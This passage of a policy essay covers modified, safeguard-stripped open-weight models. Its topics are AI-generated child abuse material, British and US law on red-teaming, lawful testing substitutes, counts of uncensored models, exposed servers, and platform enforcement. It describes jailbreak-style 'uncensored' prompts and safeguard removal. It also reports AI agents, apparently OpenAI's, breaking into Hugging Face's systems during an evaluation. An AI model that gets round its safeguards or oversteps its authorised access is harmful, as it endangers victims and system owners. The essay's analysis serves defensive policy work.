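Neither organisation reports what share involves modified open-weight models. Companies report what they find on their own services, so a model running on someone's own computer generates no reports. The IWF does find files that people made privately and then shared, but there is often no reliable way to tell from a picture which model made it.

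The evidence linking this material to open models is therefore mostly descriptive. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* says that many of the images come from open-source models whose training data included real abuse. The factsheet describes a webpage, found by the IWF, that linked to models altered to reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. But people also misuse closed systems. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* discusses images made with Grok, a chatbot that xAI both develops and runs.

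The IWF's totals cover only images and videos, so they don't show what people do with a modified Llama or Gemma. Nobody seems to publish an equivalent count of written material.

### Whether written material adds anything

People wrote stories of this kind long before language models existed, and anyone can write one. A defender of open models could make the marginal-risk argument here too, saying that one more story about an invented child adds almost nothing to the existing stock and has no victim. That argument has some force when the characters are invented. The IWF states that AI-made abuse material fuels sexual interest in children and raises the risk of physical abuse, but it defines that material as images and video, and its summary includes no measurement of the effect.

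One reply is that a model can produce far more than any writer can. For images, volume is clearly harmful. AISI points out that police have to work through more files to identify children in real danger. Text about invented people creates much less of that work.

A better reply is that a model personalises what it writes to one person's request and can keep responding, which a published story can't do. IWF analysts have found AI-made abuse images on chatbot services that encourage users to act out simulated abuse, so text and imagery already appear together. If encouragement from a modified model worries counterterrorism researchers, it should worry child-protection specialists too, although nobody knows how often such conversations lead anyone to offend.

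The argument fails when the text is about a real child. Existing stories about other people are no substitute for one that names a particular child, which somebody could use to humiliate or threaten that child. The same is true of images, and there is some evidence of the scale. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Not all of these images involved AI.

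The newspaper did not report whether Gemma's stories were about real or invented children. Readers would have learned more about the harm from that detail than from a second example.

### British law on testing

The Financial Times and Alice could have committed a serious crime if they had tested an image model in the same way in Britain. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that Parliament extended the law to realistic synthetic images in 1994. The law applies whether or not the child exists. AISI reports that developers and charities therefore could not test models directly, and that most companies relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

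To get round this, the government announced in November 2025 that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers, according to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source as reports*. In the House of Lords, the government promised strict conditions and oversight, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records. AISI expects the safeguards to prevent leaks, limit what testers may do and protect testers' wellbeing.

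The power took effect on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed, under the commencement rules in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). But it is only a power to make regulations. The new defence will protect a tester only after Parliament has approved the regulations and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. The government's factsheet from May names no authorised tester.

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model or other tool designed or altered to create abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence did not take effect when the Act passed, and ministers choose its starting date. It targets offenders who adapt models for this purpose, and according to the factsheet, it will not criminalise AI developers. The offence covers only images, so it appears not to cover a modified Gemma 3 that writes stories.

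An evaluator charged with this offence could try to prove that they were working to prevent or detect crime. That might succeed, but few companies would want routine tests to depend on a defence they could use only once they were prosecuted.

British law treats written material less strictly than images. There is no general offence of possessing a fictional story, but publishing one can break obscenity law, and sending one can break the law on indecent messages. Possessing advice on how to abuse children is also a crime, which matters to anyone who tests whether a model will help with grooming. The new testing power can cover all of these offences. In *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, a letter to another peer, the minister Lord Hanson explained that the government had widened the power to include testing for advice on grooming techniques.

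### American law and the Stanford proposal

US law depends more on whether the child is real. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man who had modified the image model Stable Diffusion, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026). According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court held that the government could not punish him for possessing obscene AI-generated images in his own home. It considered itself bound by Supreme Court decisions from 1969 and 2002.

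The decision is narrow. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, notes that it applies only if the images show no real person and never leave the house. Gullon-Scott also notes that the judge invited the Supreme Court to revisit its precedents. Prosecutors had also charged Anderegg with producing and distributing the images, but ISBA's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026) describes the dismissal of only the possession charge.

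The ruling therefore gives very little protection to a company's safety team, which works in an office and would have to produce the images. Another appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene drawings of fictional children, as Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reports. An evaluator who generates images on a remote server and receives them back might face a similar charge.

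Stories raise fewer legal problems. The statute in the Anderegg case covers visual depictions, so written material falls under general obscenity law. Prosecutors can use that law against anyone who distributes an obscene story, but the 1969 decision protects private possession at home. In both countries, a test like the newspaper's is therefore less risky than a test of an image model, though a tester would still need legal advice.

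Researchers at Stanford have proposed that Congress create a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that try to make their own models produce abuse material to fix them. One of the researchers, Riana Pfefferkorn, argued in the New York Times that current law doesn't adequately separate well-meaning testers from malicious users, which scares companies away from testing. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes the passage.

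A safe harbour would help most with closed models, because a company that finds a weakness can fix it for every user. Finding a weakness in an open-weight model would be useful mainly before release.

### Lawful substitutes

Most evaluators have to learn what they can without producing child sexual abuse material. The Tech Coalition's industry guidance, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, recommends that tests stay within the law and reflect how offenders really behave. These aims conflict because the most realistic tests are often illegal.

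A tester can score refusals only, by submitting a request to a language model and stopping it after the first few words, which usually show whether it is refusing. The tester can then compare the original and modified models without producing a story. This is the most practical option for a model like Gemma 3.

The first words of a reply can mislead, since a model may begin by refusing and then supply the content, or agree and then write a sanitised version. A tester could estimate how often each error occurs by generating full replies on a lawful topic that models also tend to refuse, and checking how often the opening predicted the rest.

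This method doesn't work for an image model that never refuses in words. A tester can check whether a filter blocks the prompt before the model generates an image, but someone running the model privately can switch that filter off. In some countries, submitting the prompt might also count as an attempted crime.

An organisation with legal permission to hold abuse material can train a classifier on real examples and use it to grade a model's output, so that people don't have to look at it. But the classifier doesn't make it lawful for anyone else to generate the output, so the authorised organisation has to run the whole test. Outsiders then can't check how often the classifier is wrong, and AISI lists reliable detection of abuse material in model outputs as an unsolved problem.

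A simpler tool compares files with a list of digital fingerprints of known images. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025. The tool finds copies well, but a newly generated image will not be on the list.

**Checks of training data.** Fingerprints are more useful here because a developer can use them to search for known abuse images before training. Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* refers to a report by the researcher David Thiel that documented such material in a major dataset. Removing it matters in itself because the images show real children.

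Training data free of abuse imagery doesn't prove that a model can't produce such imagery. The model may combine things it learned from lawful pictures, and an offender can add the missing material through further training. People without access to the training data also can't check whether it contains abuse imagery.

**Tests of separate abilities.** A tester can separately check the lawful abilities that abuse imagery would combine, such as producing sexual images of adults and realistic pictures of children in ordinary settings. A model that lacks one of these abilities probably can't produce realistic abuse imagery. As with a proxy benchmark, passing both tests is weaker evidence, because the model may still fail to combine the abilities. These tests also don't cover the likeness of a particular child, which offenders often add themselves.

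An authorised tester could measure what the substitutes miss, but only for the version it tests. AISI accepts that pre-release checks can't fully prevent misuse, and it is particularly concerned about open-weight models that people run on their own machines. A realistic worst-case test of an open-weight image model would require the tester to train it further, as offenders do, and so to build, under government licence, a tool for creating abuse images. The factsheet mentions possessing such tools for testing, but not making them. If the regulations forbid testers from making them, the tests will show what a model can do at release and what existing altered copies can do, but not what offenders could turn it into.

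## Evidence that modified models are used for harm

Most people who run modified models do so in private, so evidence of how they use them is mostly indirect. Models and downloads are the easiest to count, but the counts are the weakest evidence of harm. Services built on the models provide better evidence, and the best comes from cases where investigators know both the crime and the model used.

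### Counting models and downloads

The developer of the software that the Financial Times used told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 modified models with the software and downloaded them 13 million times. The Irish Times article includes no independent check of either figure.

Other counts cover modified models on Hugging Face. WXXI News reported over 6,000 in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 in July. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of criminal use, found 11,598 by tracing which models and training data each one came from. The largest count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), is 12,360.

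| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| The software's developer | More than 3,500 | Models made with his software |
| WXXI News | More than 6,000 | Models that Hugging Face lists under one label for removed refusals |
| Stokel-Walker | More than 6,500 | Models with any of three such labels |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, about three quarters of them compressed copies |
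| 10a Labs | 12,360 | 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies, and 725 merged models and datasets |

The largest totals include compressed copies, so they are far higher than the number of distinct modified models. The developer's figure of 3,500 for late May may include copies too. 10a Labs found about 338 new originals a month in the four and a half months after his software came out, and just over half of them used it. That makes roughly 800 originals using his software by early March 2026, or about 2,800 models with the average number of copies. His figure is therefore plausible if it includes copies, but otherwise production must have sped up sharply.

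These counts also give a small, weak model the same weight as a large one. In 10a Labs' data, 41 percent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

Downloads are an even poorer guide to the number of users. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people download a model, and an automated system may download the same model again each time it starts on a new cloud server. A single ordinary model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, had 38.4 million downloads, close to the 43 million in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The most downloaded model in the study by Lin and colleagues, with over 19 million, was the unmodified Mistral 7B, which its developer had released without safeguards.

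Download counts can understate use as well. A web service may download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the models they studied on five other hosting platforms, where Hugging Face can't count the downloads.

### From users to offenders

There are good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Novelists write about crimes, and security staff study attacks. In July 2026, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of a break-in, leading closed models blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish the victim from an attacker, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*. The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and did not need a modified version. A defender whose open model also refused would have a legitimate reason to use a modified one.

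Uploaders' descriptions of their modified models suggest that few intend them for crime. Lin and colleagues searched these descriptions for stated purposes, of which a model could have several. About 44 percent of the models offered uncensored content in general and 30 percent offered erotic role-play, while fewer than 4 percent mentioned offensive hacking. But a description shows only what the uploader intended, and criminals can also use general-purpose models.

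Applications built on modified models are somewhat better evidence, although researchers disagree about how many are malicious. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub and classed 411 (25 percent) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues found 229 in an earlier search and classed 14 (6 percent) as malicious.

The definitions probably explain much of the difference. 10a Labs counted tools for hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could be a broad category. It called all the remaining applications ambiguous and none harmless. All 14 applications in the earlier study were for erotic role-play or storytelling, much of which is legal when it involves only adults. So neither percentage is a good estimate of the share built for crime.

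Publishing an application also doesn't mean that anyone uses it, and many of the 1,643 applications probably have few users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to follow, and these applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each.

Existing services provide stronger evidence. Lin and colleagues checked sites' settings, users' discussions and network traffic to identify 52 websites that used models without safeguards. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code.

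One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users had renamed two modified models, apparently to hide their origin. Users of at least 183 accounts said they had paid for membership. Earlier reporting had found role-play prompts on the service that were associated with child sexual abuse. The service banned such prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users looked for ways around the ban.

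This is good evidence that a business with paying customers used modified models and attracted people seeking abusive content. It doesn't show which model wrote any particular conversation, because the service also offered GPT-4 and other models to customers on its more expensive plans. Most of the 52 websites have the same problem, since 71 percent offered at least one model that was closed or still had its safeguards.

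### Servers exposed to the internet

To find models in use, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days scanning the internet for computers running a popular program that lets people use open-weight models on their own hardware. The program normally accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to anyone online. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the companies' own account, reports 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries. Many were short-lived, and 36 percent appeared in the scan only once.

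The figures people usually quote come from a Reuters article, which Newsmax also ran. The researchers could read the system prompt (the standing instructions for a model's behavior) for roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5 percent of those prompts could enable harmful activity, such as hacking, fraud, harassment or, in some cases, the production of child sexual abuse material.

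The share of all observed models with a visible, potentially harmful prompt is therefore:

*0.25 × 0.075 ≈ 0.019, or about 2 percent*

Another 23 percent had visible prompts that the researchers did not put in this category. The prompts of the remaining 75 percent are unknown, so the true share could in principle be anywhere from 2 to 77 percent. If the hidden prompts resembled the visible ones, the share would be 7.5 percent. But operators whose prompts belong in this category may be more likely to hide them, and many other operators may never have written any.

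Reuters gives the quarter as a share of models, and one server often holds several, so taking 2 percent of the 175,108 servers (about 3,500) would not give a valid count of dangerous servers.

Reuters also reported hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. These are probably the servers that SentinelLABS describes as using standard "uncensored" prompts. It found at least 201 of them, about 0.1 percent of the total. Such a prompt tells a model to ignore its safety training but doesn't change its weights, and the model may still refuse. A modified model doesn't need the prompt, so the scan could easily have missed it. The study is therefore weak evidence about modified models, though both companies' figures are useful for exposed servers in general.

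The scan also shows only how a model is set up, not what people ask it to do. A careful criminal would keep the program's default setting and never appear in the data. The owner of an exposed server may be innocent, because strangers can send it requests without permission. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use these machines to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. Such misuse would often involve an unmodified open-weight model on a badly configured server.

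### Cases that name a model

Criminals discuss modified models on underground forums. Lin and colleagues searched three of these forums and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a cheaper alternative. Some sellers claimed that their product ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model. The listings show supply and interest, but sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and the listings don't show that anyone used these products to commit a crime.

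WXXI News reports that someone in a chat room that supported the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. It also reports that when a user on a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls, someone recommended the software that the Financial Times later tested. Neither account describes a completed crime. The first claim is unverified and names no model, and the second account shows only that someone gave advice.

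The evidence is much stronger for images. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. American prosecutors in the case against Steven Anderegg also named the open model Stable Diffusion, which he had modified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes open-weight models as "empirically common for some forms of misuse", and the evidence is clearest for abuse imagery. None of this shows misuse of Llama 3.3 or Gemma 3, which produce only text.

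Misuse of closed models is better documented than misuse of modified open models. SentinelLABS notes that providers of closed models have reported criminal groups and state-backed hackers using their services for spam, phishing, disinformation and break-ins. According to WXXI News, people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. But the companies that run closed models have records to search, so the number of published cases mostly reflects how visible each kind of misuse is, not which models criminals prefer.

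### Attributing an attack

Even a victim with detailed records may be unable to identify the model behind an attack. After the July break-in, Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker's AI agents, but it couldn't tell whether the agents ran on an open-weight model or on a closed one whose safeguards someone had bypassed. OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a security evaluation. Without OpenAI's investigation, people could easily have blamed a modified open model.

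Attackers can also combine models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites an experiment in which researchers produced ransomware using an uncensored model together with a more capable one that still had its safeguards. A real attack carried out this way would be only partly attributable to the modified model.

Identifying the model would also not settle who else bears some responsibility. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Stephen Casper and three co-authors make nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack. Making predictions in advance is useful because almost any earlier decision can look like an obvious mistake after an attack.

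If the attacker used a modified model, investigators could ask whether the original developer had tested altered versions before releasing the weights. They could also ask whether a hosting platform kept distributing the modified copy after learning its purpose, and whether a government had ignored warnings or failed to require basic tests.

As with marginal risk, a mistake matters only if avoiding it would have changed the outcome. For example, removing a modified copy of a model from a website does little to stop someone who can alter the original in ten minutes, but it may stop a beginner who can't.

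### What hosting platforms allow

Hugging Face prohibits content designed to damage or gain unauthorised access to systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to a copy of its rules in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. A general-purpose model altered to stop refusing requests does not clearly break these rules. It will write malicious code on request, but the person who altered it may have wanted it for fiction or research.

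Hugging Face's enforcement seems inconsistent. In early October 2026, the company took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still offered another modified GLM-5.3 on the site, although users had to accept conditions to download it. Models from other creators that were marketed for cyberattacks were also still available, including one whose creators claimed it had produced working ransomware in a test. Hugging Face did not respond when he asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

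An uploader can easily avoid a rule based on a model's purpose by deleting a sentence from the description, without changing the weights. A ban on every modified model would prevent this but would also remove models that people use legitimately. As a compromise, a platform could remove models that their creators market for crime and restrict access to the most capable of the others. Access conditions would give the platform a record of who had asked for the files, though people could lie or pass on copies.

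Hugging Face also depends heavily on its users to report problems. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a feature for flagging content that breaks the rules, as well as warning labels and research into which models people are most likely to misuse. Lin and colleagues report that the company acts against models without safeguards only after a user complains. People who want such a model have little reason to report it.

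Image models show the same weakness. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that dozens of models for making pornographic images of celebrities remained on Hugging Face in breach of its policy. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes in *Hugging Face* that reports of harmful uploads continue, although the company says it removes such models.

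Removing a model works poorly once other people have copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people, its users organised to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. 10a Labs expects modified language models to survive the same way, because different accounts and sites hold copies.

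However, three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One of them, which made 11 percent of the copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs doesn't report who removed it or whether the models are still available elsewhere. Action against a few large accounts could make modified models harder for beginners to find, even if it couldn't eliminate them.

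### What the lack of known cases means

Since offline use leaves the developer no record and a victim may never learn that the criminal used AI, the absence of a confirmed case can mean that misuse is rare or that it is hard to see. Suppose each crime committed with a modified model has a probability *d* of becoming public with the model identified. If there are *n* such crimes and they come to light independently, then:

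*chance of no public case = (1 − d)ⁿ*

If *d* is 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that a hundred crimes would produce no public case. If *d* is 50 percent, the chance is only 3 percent after just five crimes. The real value is unknown, but it must vary greatly between types of crime, because police rarely examine the computer of someone who sends scam messages but would search everything a mass murderer owned.

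A lack of known cases therefore provides almost no reassurance about fraud and somewhat more about mass-casualty attacks. The Belfer Center paper treats the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as still to come. If that is right, modified models have not yet led to many successful attacks on that scale. That is much weaker evidence about failed attempts, or about what more capable models will make possible.

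The most informative evidence would come from computers that police seize. Investigators could match a model file against public copies to identify the suspect's version, then compare the timing of saved conversations with that of the crime. The suspect's search history would help show whether the model had provided anything that websites hadn't. A downloaded model with no saved conversations would be much weaker evidence, since the suspect might never have used it for the crime.

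Researchers can use decoys to learn what people ask for without waiting for a crime. The non-profit AI Forensics put an image-editing tool on Hugging Face that recorded requests but produced no images. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the tool received 1,081 requests within a week. Of these, 73 percent were sexual, and 6.7 percent of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor. One person could have sent several of them, and the users of a public image tool may differ from people who run language models at home. But the decoy recorded actual user requests, which download counts can't provide. Researchers could do the same with a decoy language model that recorded requests and returned only harmless replies.

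Police could also report how many of the computers they examined in fraud, hacking and terrorism cases contained a modified model, including the cases where they found none. This count would begin to show how common misuse is, while a few striking prosecutions would prove only that it happens.
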